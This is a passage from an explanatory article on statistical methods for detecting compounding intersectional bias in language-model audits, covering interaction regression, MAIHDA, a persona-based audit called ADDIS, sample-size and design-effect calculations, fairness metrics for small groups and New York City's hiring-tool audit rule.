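*HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies a similar idea to answers that fall into categories. The program takes an existing sentence, swaps two identity words at once, and discards the new sentence if the swap changes its grammatical structure. It then compares the model's answers to the two sentences. A changed answer counts as an intersectional bias error, and the error is "hidden" if swapping either word alone leaves the answer unchanged. In the paper's tests, 14.61% of the generated inputs exposed an error, and 16.62% of those errors were hidden.

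A hidden error looks like an interaction but can occur without one. Suppose a model approves applicants it rates at 70 or above, and it rates one applicant at 74. Swapping one identity word lowers the rating by 2 points, and swapping the other lowers it by 3. The applicant still passes with either swap alone, at 72 or 71, but both swaps together lower the rating to 69, and the model rejects the applicant. The program would report a hidden error even though the two effects add exactly.

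The rule can also miss compounding. If the applicant had started at 71, the first swap alone would have led to a rejection. An extra penalty on the combination, however large, would then not have produced a hidden error.

Rahul and colleagues applied the rule to quartets from their own audit of personality judgements. It flagged every pair of attributes in every model, including a pair they had chosen because they expected little interaction. It also flagged nearly every question in simulated data with no interaction. Its flags agreed with the measured interactions barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.059, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rahul and colleagues don't take this to mean that the program fails at its main purpose, which is to find inputs that a model handles badly.

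### Regression with an interaction term

Regression is the usual method when the data don't come in neat quartets. For the job applications, the equation is:

*score = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × Black + β₃ × (woman × Black) + error*

The variables *woman* and *Black* are 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. Their product is 1 only for Black women, so β₃ is what remains of their score after subtracting β₀ and the two separate effects, β₁ and β₂. With the 20 scores in the table, β₀ is 64.2, β₁ is −2.2, β₂ is −2.4 and β₃ is −2.0, the same interaction as before.

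The estimate is the same, but its standard error depends on what else the equation includes. If the researcher ignores which application each score came from, the standard error of β₃ is 12.5 points, because the large differences in quality between applications count as noise. Giving each application its own baseline reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points. Without these baselines, a researcher can easily miss an interaction that they could have detected with the same data.

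Ordinary regression also assumes that the errors are independent of each other and equally spread out in every cell. Relying on the second assumption can produce false alarms. Rahul and colleagues ran a separate regression for each question on synthetic questionnaire answers that contained no interactions. Every dataset had at least one false alarm with classical standard errors, which assume equal spread, but only 3.3% did with HC3 standard errors, which allow the spread to vary.

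A regression can detect only the interactions that the researcher includes as product terms. A pair of attributes with three and four values needs (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 of these terms, and combinations of three or four attributes need many more. *Understanding unequal ageing* says that including every term isn't feasible, because some cells become too small and the results too hard to interpret.

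### Comparing models with and without the term

Another way to test the interaction is to fit the regression with and without the product term and see whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would. Statisticians call these models nested because the smaller one is the larger one with β₃ set to zero.

In the invented data, the additive version with a baseline for each application has a total squared error of 51.5. Including the product term lowers it to 46.5. Adding a term never makes the fit worse, so some improvement is expected even if the true interaction is zero. With so few scores, an improvement at least this large would happen about 28% of the time if the true interaction were zero.

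When there is only one product term, this comparison is equivalent to testing β₃ directly. It is more useful when a pair of attributes has several terms, because it tests them all at once with a single p-value. But a significant result doesn't show which cell departs from addition, and terms that contribute nothing can make one strong interaction harder to detect.

PERMANOVA, a version of analysis of variance that uses random reshuffling and can handle many outcomes at once, has the same limitation. When Rahul and colleagues planted a few interactions in synthetic data, it found 73% of them. But the test flags every cell in a significant pair, and only 2% of the flagged cells contained a planted interaction.

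### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists often use a method called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, when they have many cells. Instead of adding a coefficient for every interaction, it gives each cell a random deviation from its additive prediction:

*outcome = additive prediction for cell j + uⱼ + individual error*

Here *uⱼ* is the deviation of cell *j*. MAIHDA assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, so it needs only one extra number, the curve's variance, to describe them all. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a simulated survey of 33,000 people, divided into 384 cells by sex, race, education, income and age. MAIHDA needs 13 coefficients and the variance, while a regression with every possible interaction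 would need 384 coefficients.

The researcher first fits the model without any single-axis effects, so the variance of *u* measures how much the cells differ overall. The researcher then adds the single-axis effects, and the variance of *u* now measures only departures from addition. If the variance falls from 10 to 1, the single-axis effects account for 90% of the variance between cells and interactions account for the remaining 10%.

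MAIHDA also shrinks each cell's deviation towards zero, because a small cell can look extreme by chance. It multiplies the raw deviation by a reliability factor:

*R = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ/n)*

In this formula, σ²ᵤ is the variance between cells, σ²ₑ is the variance between individuals within a cell, and *n* is the number of observations in the cell. Suppose σ²ᵤ is 4, σ²ₑ is 100, and two cells are each 6 points below their additive predictions. For a cell with 400 observations, *R* is 0.94 and the estimated deviation is −5.6. For a cell with 25 observations, *R* is 0.5 and the estimated deviation is −3.

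Shrinkage can greatly narrow the range of cell averages. In the simulated survey, the average level of a blood-sugar marker ranges from 23.5 to 53.8 across the 384 cells. After shrinkage in the model without single-axis effects, the averages range from 34.2 to 48.1.

Shrinkage makes false alarms less likely but can hide real interactions. If most cells match the additive prediction almost exactly, σ²ᵤ is small, so the model shrinks even a real departure in a single cell toward zero. It shrinks estimates for small cells the most, and in surveys these cells often represent minorities. Evans and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the smallest cells all belong to the same group. They cite simulations in which the method was accurate with only about ten observations per cell, but note that researchers have tested this only under limited conditions.

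*Understanding unequal ageing* describes a dispute over what MAIHDA can show about intersectional disadvantage. Lizotte and co-authors raised concerns, and Evans, who first proposed this use of multilevel models, replied with co-authors that the concerns were unfounded.

### An audit with 10,000 invented people

Survey methods usually deal with one outcome at a time, but an audit of a language model can collect dozens of answers about each person. Rahul and colleagues designed a test for this situation and used it in an audit published in November 2026.

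The study used 10,000 synthetic Indian personas, each with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion, and caste or community. The attributes were assigned independently, except that religion had to fit caste. The personas therefore show how models react to combinations of labels, but they don't reflect the make-up of India's population.

Each persona appears in a short scene. In one, a woman waiting for a ferry is described as a young adult, a lesbian, and a member of a lower-middle-class Hindu family of the Kamma caste. The model then rates, from 1 to 5, how far it agrees that "This person is the life of the party". The researchers asked 82 such questions about every persona, one per prompt, taken from standard questionnaires on personality, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. The audit covered 13 open models with up to 24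 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Combining the six attributes two at a time produces 971 cells. Rahul and colleagues didn't test combinations of caste and religion, many of which were empty by design, or 47 combinations of caste and class that had fewer than 50 personas. That left 738 cells.

One analysis treats the answer to each question as a separate outcome, and the other combines the answers into nine trait scores, such as extraversion and anxiety.

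### Measuring distance from the additive prediction

The researchers first fitted a regression with all six attributes and no interactions, which gives an additive prediction for every persona. They then calculated an additive residual distance for each cell, which is how far the cell's average answers lie from its average prediction, with all the questions or traits taken together.

In the earlier example, addition alone put a Muslim woman 5 points from a Hindu man, which met the single-attribute criterion. Her additive residual distance is zero. If the model rated her 5.5 points higher on depression instead of the predicted 4, that residual distance would be 1.5.

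The regression has to include all six attributes even though each cell combines only two. If a cell happened to contain more poor personas than usual, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a regression without class.

A distance can't be negative, so noise always pushes it above zero, especially in small cells. A distance of 1.5 therefore means little until the researcher knows what distances noise alone would produce.

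### Why shuffling the labels gives the wrong comparison

A common way to estimate noise is to shuffle the identity labels among the personas many times and recalculate the result each time. Shuffling breaks every link between identity and answers, so it shows the results to expect if identity had no effect. But a test for interaction requires a comparison with the results to expect if identity had effects that only added. If a model responds to gender and religion separately, its real answers will differ from the shuffled ones even without an interaction, and the test will give false positives.

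Rahul and colleagues instead used a method devised by the statisticians David Freedman and David Lane, which keeps the single-axis effects and removes only the interactions. It works as follows:

1. Split each persona's answers into the additive prediction and a residual, which is whatever the prediction doesn't explain.
2. Keep the prediction, but flip the sign of the residual at random, as in the test on the five job applications.
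3. Add the two parts back together to get a new dataset.
4. Fit the additive regression again and recalculate the distance for every cell.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times.

An interaction in a cell shifts the residuals of all the personas in that cell in the same direction. After the sign flips, about half of these shifts go in each direction, so the interaction cancels out. The single-axis effects remain because they are in the prediction, and the noise keeps its size because a flip changes only its sign.

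The test works only if the residuals of different personas are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Independence is doubtful because the personas share 50 scene templates. When the researchers added the templates to the regression, false-alarm rates in synthetic data hardly changed, and at least 94% of each model's flagged cells remained significant.

### Controlling errors across 738 cells

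At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a model with no interactions would still produce about 37 false flags in 738 tests. Rahul and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance of even one false flag in the whole audit of a model. This chance is called the family-wise error rate.

To make the cells comparable, they first expressed each distance as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what noise typically produces in that cell. They then recorded the highest z-score among all the cells in each of the 2,000 datasets without interactions. They flagged a cell in the real data only if its z-score was higher than 95% of those maxima. They named the complete procedure ADDIS, for Additive Intersectional Screen.

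### The test on synthetic data

Nobody knows which interactions a real model's answers contain, so real answers can't show whether a method works. Rahul and colleagues therefore built 150 datasets from the answers of three models, keeping the single-axis effects and removing every interaction. Any flag in these datasets is false. They then planted interactions of a known size, equal to one standard deviation of the residuals, and counted how many each method found:

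| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
| Single-attribute criterion, Freedman–Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

Using the Freedman–Lane method with the single-attribute criterion eliminates nearly all its false flags, but the corrected criterion detects only about a third of the planted interactions. This is because it still measures distance from the average person, and an interaction at a right angle to a cell's additive shift barely changes that distance. When the researchers planted right-angle interactions of 0.4 standard deviations, the corrected criterion detected none of them and ADDIS detected 53%. For interactions of the same size along the line of the shift, the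 criterion detected 43% and ADDIS 38%.

The comparison that produced the 84% figure favours ADDIS, as its designers acknowledge, because they planted a pattern that ADDIS had already detected in real answers. ADDIS does worse when an interaction affects only one of the 82 questions, because a change in one answer has little influence on the total distance. It found 53% of such interactions. Separate regressions with HC3 standard errors found 97%, but almost half of the cells they flagged were false positives.

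ADDIS also misses most small interactions. When the same pattern was planted at several sizes and every question was treated separately, ADDIS found all of the interactions of one standard deviation, about half of those of 0.5 standard deviations and 4% of those of 0.2.

### What the models' answers contained

On the real trait scores, the single-attribute criterion with shuffled labels flagged an average of 52 cells per open model (7.1% of those tested), while ADDIS flagged an average of 22 (3.0%). Only about nine cells per model were on both lists, so the two tests differ in more than strictness. In every model, some of the cells ADDIS flagged were closer to the average than one of their attributes alone, so the single-attribute criterion would miss them at any threshold.

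The share of a model's cells flagged as interacting depends on whether the test uses trait scores or separate questions. ADDIS flagged 7.5% of cells when the researchers treated the 82 questions separately. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it flagged 11 cells on the trait scores and 56 on the separate questions.

The clearest pattern was an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation. The 12 cells for this pair made up less than 2% of those tested but accounted for a third of the flags on trait scores. The cells for queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people each showed an interaction in all 13 open models, and the cell for queer men showed one in 12. DeepSeek showed all three interactions. MAIHDA and separate regressions for each question also found interactions in these three cells in at least 12 of the 13 models, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of ADDIS.

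The three cells are not independent findings, because one strong interaction also shifts the other cells in its row and column. When the researchers added the queer transgender cell to the additive regression, the cell for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models. Some other flags may reflect confusion over contradictory descriptions. Because the attributes were independent, the data included men described as lesbians, and that cell was flagged in 9 models on the trait scores.

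For queer transgender personas, the interaction was mostly favourable. Models attributed more extraversion, agreeableness and empathy to them than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. They also attributed less anxiety than predicted, which is the opposite of compounding, though the anxiety shift was small, at 0.28 points in a typical model on a scale from 0 to 21. ADDIS could detect this interaction because small shifts appeared across many questions at once.

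### The caste and class interaction

The 10,000 personas gave weak evidence about caste. With 31 castes and communities and six levels of wealth, a typical combination had about 54 personas, and no combination involving caste was flagged in more than 4 of the 13 open models. An auditor could have concluded from the few flags that caste effects add to the others.

Rahul and colleagues then ran counterfactual quartets on four pairs of labels. They chose one pair, a small change in age and a small change in class, as a yardstick, because they expected it to show little interaction:

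| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Open models where it exceeded the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class (yardstick) | 0.47 | – |

The quartets confirmed the interaction between transgender identity and queer orientation, and showed one between caste and class that was nearly as large. Dalits are at the bottom of the traditional caste hierarchy. Most models attributed more conscientiousness to poor working-class Dalits than expected from the separate labels, and many attributed less extraversion and neuroticism. For anxiety and depression, the direction of the difference varied between models.

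In the main audit, ADDIS had flagged the cell for poor working-class Dalits in only two models, and only when it treated the questions separately. The quartets could detect the interaction because each compared a persona with an otherwise identical one, which removed the noise from differences in age, religion or scene. But this worked only because the researchers had decided to look there, and they tested just one of hundreds of possible caste pairs.

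### Rounded answers and reworded prompts

The synthetic data in the table above allowed fractional answers, but real questionnaire answers are whole numbers. On average, rounding alone created a detectable interaction in about 3 of the 738 cells. When Rahul and colleagues repeated the test on rounded data, ADDIS gave a false flag in 20% of the datasets instead of the intended 5%.

That figure excludes flags in cells where rounding alone had produced a detectable interaction. If those flags count as false too, the rate is 40%. The researchers report both rates, though a literal reading of their preregistered plan commits them to the stricter count. The published alternatives they tried did worse even under the lenient count, with MAIHDA giving false flags in 97% of the datasets and PERMANOVA in 73%. The single-attribute criterion with the Freedman–Lane method gave false flags in only 5.3%,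 but it found just 5.2% of planted interactions of one standard deviation, compared with 29.5% for ADDIS.

In a further check, the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, and the false-alarm rate fell back to about 5%. So the extra flags come from real departures from addition on the answer scale. These departures may have more to do with the questionnaire than with how a model treats identities, so a single flagged cell is weak evidence.

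To check whether the results replicated, the researchers retested five of the models on 5,000 new personas, and 52% of the flagged cells were significant again. The new sample was half the size of the original, so some real but weak interactions would have missed significance anyway. The two transgender cells were significant again in all five models.

Rewording the prompts affected the direction of an interaction more than whether one appeared. The researchers reworded every prompt in two ways for 12 of the models. Most still showed interactions between gender identity and orientation. But the number of models that attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than addition predicts fell from 7 under the original wording to 5 under one rewording and 1 under the other. An audit that uses a single wording could therefore report that two identities offset each other when another wording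 would have given a different result.

Even a stable direction wouldn't show whether anyone is worse off. A model that predicts less anxiety for queer transgender people could avoid stereotyping them in one setting and overlook a patient who needs help in another. ADDIS measures only the distance from the additive prediction, and Rahul and colleagues say auditors have to judge harm separately.

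## Why samples for combined groups are small

Even with 10,000 invented people, Rahul and colleagues had too few in each combination of caste and class to detect an interaction that they later found using quartets. Small samples for each combination are a problem in most intersectional tests, but the cause depends on the data. In records of real people, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of people. Researchers who write prompts can always collect more answers from the model, so small samples in a prompt experiment usually result from its design.

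### Combinations multiply faster than people

Himmelreich and colleagues estimate how many groups a fairness audit in Europe might have to cover. They combine three attributes with two values each, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds, and twelve nationalities or localities, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. They left out age, and adding five age bands would raise the count to 12,960. A dataset of 10,000 people would then have fewer people than groups.

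Real groups also differ greatly in size. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each cell of a widely used set of US census records:

| Attributes combined | Median cell | Smallest cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

A rate estimated from five people is very imprecise. If 20% of a group has a high income, the standard error of the estimate is 18 percentage points, and there is a one-in-three chance that none of the five has a high income. The measured rate would then be zero, and a metric that divides another group's rate by it would be infinite or undefined.

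Researchers often merge small groups to get larger samples. For their experiments on the census data, Foulds and colleagues combined Native Americans with people of "other" race because both groups had very few members. Results for the merged group can't show how a system treats Native American women specifically.

The shortage is worse when an auditor compares error rates, because that requires knowing the right answer for each person, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Himmelreich and colleagues note that such data are costly to collect, so they are scarce even before anyone divides them into groups.

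### Why prompt experiments have small cells too

These constraints don't apply when an auditor invents the people in the prompts. The auditor can write a prompt about a Native American woman as easily as one about a white man, and can write as many as they like, though such audits have other limits.

Samples for combined groups are small partly because realistic job applications and medical cases take time to write, so many audits use a few dozen scenarios and run each one repeatedly. The supply of suitable names is also limited, because each extra attribute a name has to signal leaves fewer names to choose from.

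Collecting and scoring answers can limit sample size. A program can record a score, but a person may have to judge whether a letter of recommendation is condescending. Even with automatic scoring, the number of questions can become a burden. Rahul and colleagues asked each model 82 questions about each persona, or about 820,000 in total. Using 400 personas instead of about 54 for each of their 186 combinations of caste and class would have required roughly 6.1 million questions per model.

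Some researchers design a test for single attributes and add combinations later. The combined groups may then have 20 prompts each, while the original groups have hundreds.

### Why more answers are not always more evidence

Running the same prompts more often may do little to fix a small sample. Suppose a researcher writes ten job applications and collects 100 scores for each. If the model gives each application nearly the same score every time, the 1,000 scores contain little more information than one score per application would.

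Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two answers from the same source are no more alike than answers from different sources, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* answers from each source, the effective sample size is:

*effective sample size = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

The denominator is called the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 1,000 scores are equivalent to about 20 independent ones (1,000/50.5). More repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of sources divided by ρ, which here is 10/0.5 = 20.

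ρ is often high when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the main set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each, with the models set to give nearly the same answer every time. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

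Varying the details of a template adds less information than the number of prompts suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on school maths problems generated from templates. The model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. For the ten-template sets, a 95% confidence interval that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

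Testing more models doesn't replace testing more scenarios either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models shared so many mistakes that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of five was equivalent to 1.96. If five models all penalise Black women in one template, something about that template may be the cause.

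None of these four studies tested for compounding, and ρ varies by task. Qiu also found that coding tasks from the same software project were only slightly alike, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. An auditor therefore has to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results on similar prompts.

### When scenarios cancel out and names don't

The design effect can also understate how much information a sample holds. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. For comparisons between different prompts, these were equivalent to only 407 independent answers. But every model answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled out in comparisons between models, and applying the design effect to those comparisons would have been a mistake.

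Counterfactual quartets have the same advantage, since the strength of each application cancels out. The interaction still varies between applications, because a model may penalise Black women applying for engineering jobs but not those applying for nursing jobs. Repeating a prompt doesn't reduce that variation.

Suppose the true interaction varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 points, and repeated answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With *T* scenarios and *m* repeats of each prompt, the standard error of the average interaction is √(4²/*T* + 4 × 5²/(*Tm*)):

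| Scenarios | Repeats of each prompt | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 400 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4,000 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 400 | 1.1 points |

A hundred scenarios run once give a more precise result than ten scenarios run a hundred times, with a tenth of the calls.

Names don't cancel out in this way, because each name belongs to only one cell. The audit of start-up pitches described earlier made 450 calls for each combination of gender and origin, or 150 for each of three names. If ρ between answers that share a name were only 0.1, those 450 calls would provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. Raising that number above 30 would require more names, no matter how many calls were made.

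### What it costs to test an interaction

A test for an interaction needs more observations than a test for a single-axis effect, even when the observations are independent. The statistician Andrew Gelman explained why in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

Suppose *N* observations are divided equally among four cells, and the scores within each cell have standard deviation σ. The variance of an average is σ² divided by the number of observations averaged, and the variance of the difference between two averages is the sum of their variances.

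1. **The single-axis effect of gender** compares all men with all women, so each average uses *N*/2 observations. The standard error is √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.
2. **The interaction** compares the gender gap among Black applicants with the gender gap among white applicants. It uses four averages of *N*/4 observations each, so the standard error is √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a single-axis effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the single-axis effect takes four times the data, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times the data.

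To get 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a gender gap of 0.2 standard deviations, that means 0.2σ = 2.8 × 2σ/√*N*, which gives an *N* of about 785. The same calculation for the interaction gives:

| Effect to detect | Size in standard deviations | Total observations | Observations per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, averaged over race | 0.2 | 785 | 196 |
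| Interaction of the same size | 0.2 | 3,140 | 785 |
| Interaction half as large | 0.1 | 12,560 | 3,140 |

If a person had to read each answer for three minutes, the second row would take 157 hours and the third 628.

With 785 observations, an auditor has 80% power to detect the gender gap, about 29% to detect an interaction of the same size, and only 10% to detect an interaction half that size. Auditors can easily run an underpowered study by accident, because a sample that seems ample for the gender gap is far too small to detect an interaction.

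The standard error doubles as a matter of arithmetic, but the figure of sixteen also depends on the interaction being half as large as the single-axis effect. If the average gender gap is 0.2, the gap would then be 0.15 for white applicants and 0.25 for Black applicants. Gelman considers other cases in a follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, the interaction is as large as the average gap, and the factor is four. If they are 0 and 0.4, the interaction is twice as large as the average gap, and the two tests need the same amount of data. A model that penalises only Black women is therefore much easier to detect than one that penalises all women, and Black women slightly more.

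The factor also depends on how the single-axis effect is defined. If it is the gender gap among white applicants only, its estimate uses half the data. The interaction's standard error is then about 1.4 times as large, rather than twice as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes only twice as much data.

Disparities in language models are often small. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 single-axis biases that averaged 3.4 percentage points, in tests with 766 to 2,500 pairs of prompts. Detecting an interaction half that size, 1.7 points, with the same power would take roughly 12,000 to 40,000 pairs.

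Quartets reduce the number of observations needed, because σ then excludes differences in quality between applications. But they can't make up for having too few observations in one cell. When the cells differ in size, the standard error of the interaction is σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + 1/*n*₃ + 1/*n*₄), where each *n* is the number of independent observations in a cell. If one cell has 20, the standard error can't fall below σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, however large the other three are. The smallest interaction that such a test could detect with 80% power is about 0.63 standard deviations.

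### How small samples exaggerate

A small sample can hide a real interaction, but it can also make disparities look larger than they are. If a model approves exactly half of the applicants in each of 100 cells, and an auditor checks 25 applicants per cell, the lowest observed approval rate will typically be about 25% and the highest about 75%. An auditor who reports the worst-treated group will then find a large disparity in a model that has none. With 400 applicants per cell, the lowest rate would typically be about 44%.

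Requiring statistical significance doesn't solve the problem, because in a weak study only an overestimate can be significant. In Gelman's example of a test with 10% power, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors from zero, but an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. In the 785-observation study, significant estimates of a true interaction of 0.1 standard deviations would average about 0.34.

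*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with and without a language model, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With groups of that size, a gap has to be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The gap in the group that wrote without a model was 0.66 (p = 0.045), and the paper advises caution about it. If the true gap were 0.2, any significant result would be more than three times that size. The paper calculates that it would need about 63 essays per gender in each condition to detect a gap of 0.5 reliably.

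Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a common error that makes weak studies appear to find interactions. A researcher concludes that two gaps differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose the gender gap is 5 points among Black applicants and 3 points among white applicants, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first gap is significant, but the difference between the two gaps is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is weak evidence of an interaction.

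### Balancing the cells

In a prompt experiment, the best remedy is to plan the combinations from the start and give every cell the same number of scenarios and names. For a fixed total sample, equal cells give the most precise estimate of the interaction if the noise is similar in each. A full factorial design does this automatically, but each added attribute multiplies the number of prompts. Researchers who can't test every combination can choose a few in advance and test them with quartets.

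Testers can add people to a small group only when the people are invented. An auditor with hiring records can't create more applicants and has to extract more information from the existing data.

### Pooling information across cells

One way to do that is to let large cells inform the estimates for small ones. Foulds and colleagues compared several methods and recommended a hierarchical logistic regression. It predicts each cell's log-odds by adding the effects of the separate attributes, then adjusts that prediction as far as the cell's own data justify. When they kept only 1% of the census records, this method's estimate of ε, which measures the widest ratio between cells, differed from the full-data value by 0.34 on average, compared with 2.1 for the estimate from raw rates. The hierarchical model was the most reliable across datasets, though it wasn't the best at predicting outcomes on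 any single one.

Like MAIHDA, the method shrinks estimates for small cells towards an additive prediction, here in log-odds. This makes compounding harder to detect, because an additive prediction assumes there is none.

The hiring model from earlier accepts 3% of Black women, while the additive prediction in log-odds is 4.7%. If the 3% comes from 100 applicants, and cells typically depart from their predictions by 0.3 in log-odds, pooling would pull the estimate up to about 4.3% and remove nearly four-fifths of the departure from the prediction. With 10,000 applicants, the estimate would stay close to 3%.

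Pooling therefore gives good estimates of how a small group fares, but it is a poor way to decide whether the group's disadvantages compound. An auditor who uses it should also publish each cell's raw rate and size, so that readers can tell whether a small interaction reflects the data or the method.

### Tests that adapt to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between a group's rate and everyone else's. Many audits instead call a system unfair if that gap exceeds a fixed amount, such as 10 percentage points, whether the group has ten members or 10,000. The paper uses a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all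 possible rates as equally plausible, then uses the data to update how plausible each one is.

The smallest group in which a statistical test can find a disadvantage depends on the system's overall rejection rate. If the system rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections before the test finds a disadvantage. If it rejects half, the group needs nine. If it rejects 90%, no group with fewer than 35 members can show a significant disadvantage, even if the system rejects all of them. At that rate, 35 people would all be rejected by chance 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and smaller groups more often. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this boundary the resolution limit of fairness.

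The test prevents auditors from mistaking noise in a tiny group for discrimination, and it can detect small gaps in large groups that a fixed threshold would ignore. But it can't make up for the lack of data on small groups. It also compares each group with everyone else, not with the result predicted by adding the separate effects of each trait, so a significant result doesn't show compounding. An auditor who runs it on hundreds of groups must also correct for multiple tests.

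### Weighting by group size

The subgroup unfairness metric from Kearns and colleagues also accounts for small samples. It weights each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so noisy rates for tiny groups don't dominate the result. A system passes if every group's weighted gap is below a chosen limit.

Like Foulds and colleagues, Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a limit of 0.01, a system could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data, right about everyone else, and still pass. A group that is a small share of the data can still include many people, and disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data.

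Their second objection is that the weighting rewards auditors for not collecting data. In their example, a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group is 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the score is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The paper prints this as 0.014, a tenth of the correct value. With a limit of 0.05, the model passes before the extra data is collected and fails afterwards, although it treats the group the same way.

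The example keeps the overall accuracy at 85%, but giving the badly served group a larger share would lower it to about 72%. The score would then be 0.11 instead of 0.14, and the objection still holds.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor must calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The auditor must also calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the rate of the most selected group.

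The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in that group, their selection rate and the reason for leaving out the ratio.

The cut-off is a share, so it is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to analyse. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though the standard error of the group's selection rate would be only 0.7 percentage points if the tool selected 10% of them. In an audit of 200, the auditor would have to publish a ratio for a group of five. A minimum number of people, or a confidence interval beside every ratio, would deal with the noise more directly.

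The rule also doesn't require a comparison with an additive prediction, so an audit can comply without examining compounding. But since the summary includes the selection rate and number of applicants for every combination, a reader can calculate the interaction and its standard error.

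## What experiments find for gender and race together

Much of the recent evidence on gender and race together comes from résumé screening, where researchers can change only the name. Most of these researchers compared each group with white men or with a résumé without a name, and did not test for an interaction. But when they report the average for each of the four combinations of two races and two genders, anyone can calculate the interaction from those averages.

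### Black women first, Black men last

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They built these by randomly recombining work histories, education and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, and gave each one a name that signalled race and gender. Each résumé appeared under only one name, so the four groups contain different résumés, but with about 90,000 in each group, random assignment makes them almost equally qualified on average.

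The scores below are in points relative to white men. The row and column of differences are calculated from the three published figures:

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |
| Black minus white | −0.303 | +0.156 | **+0.459** |

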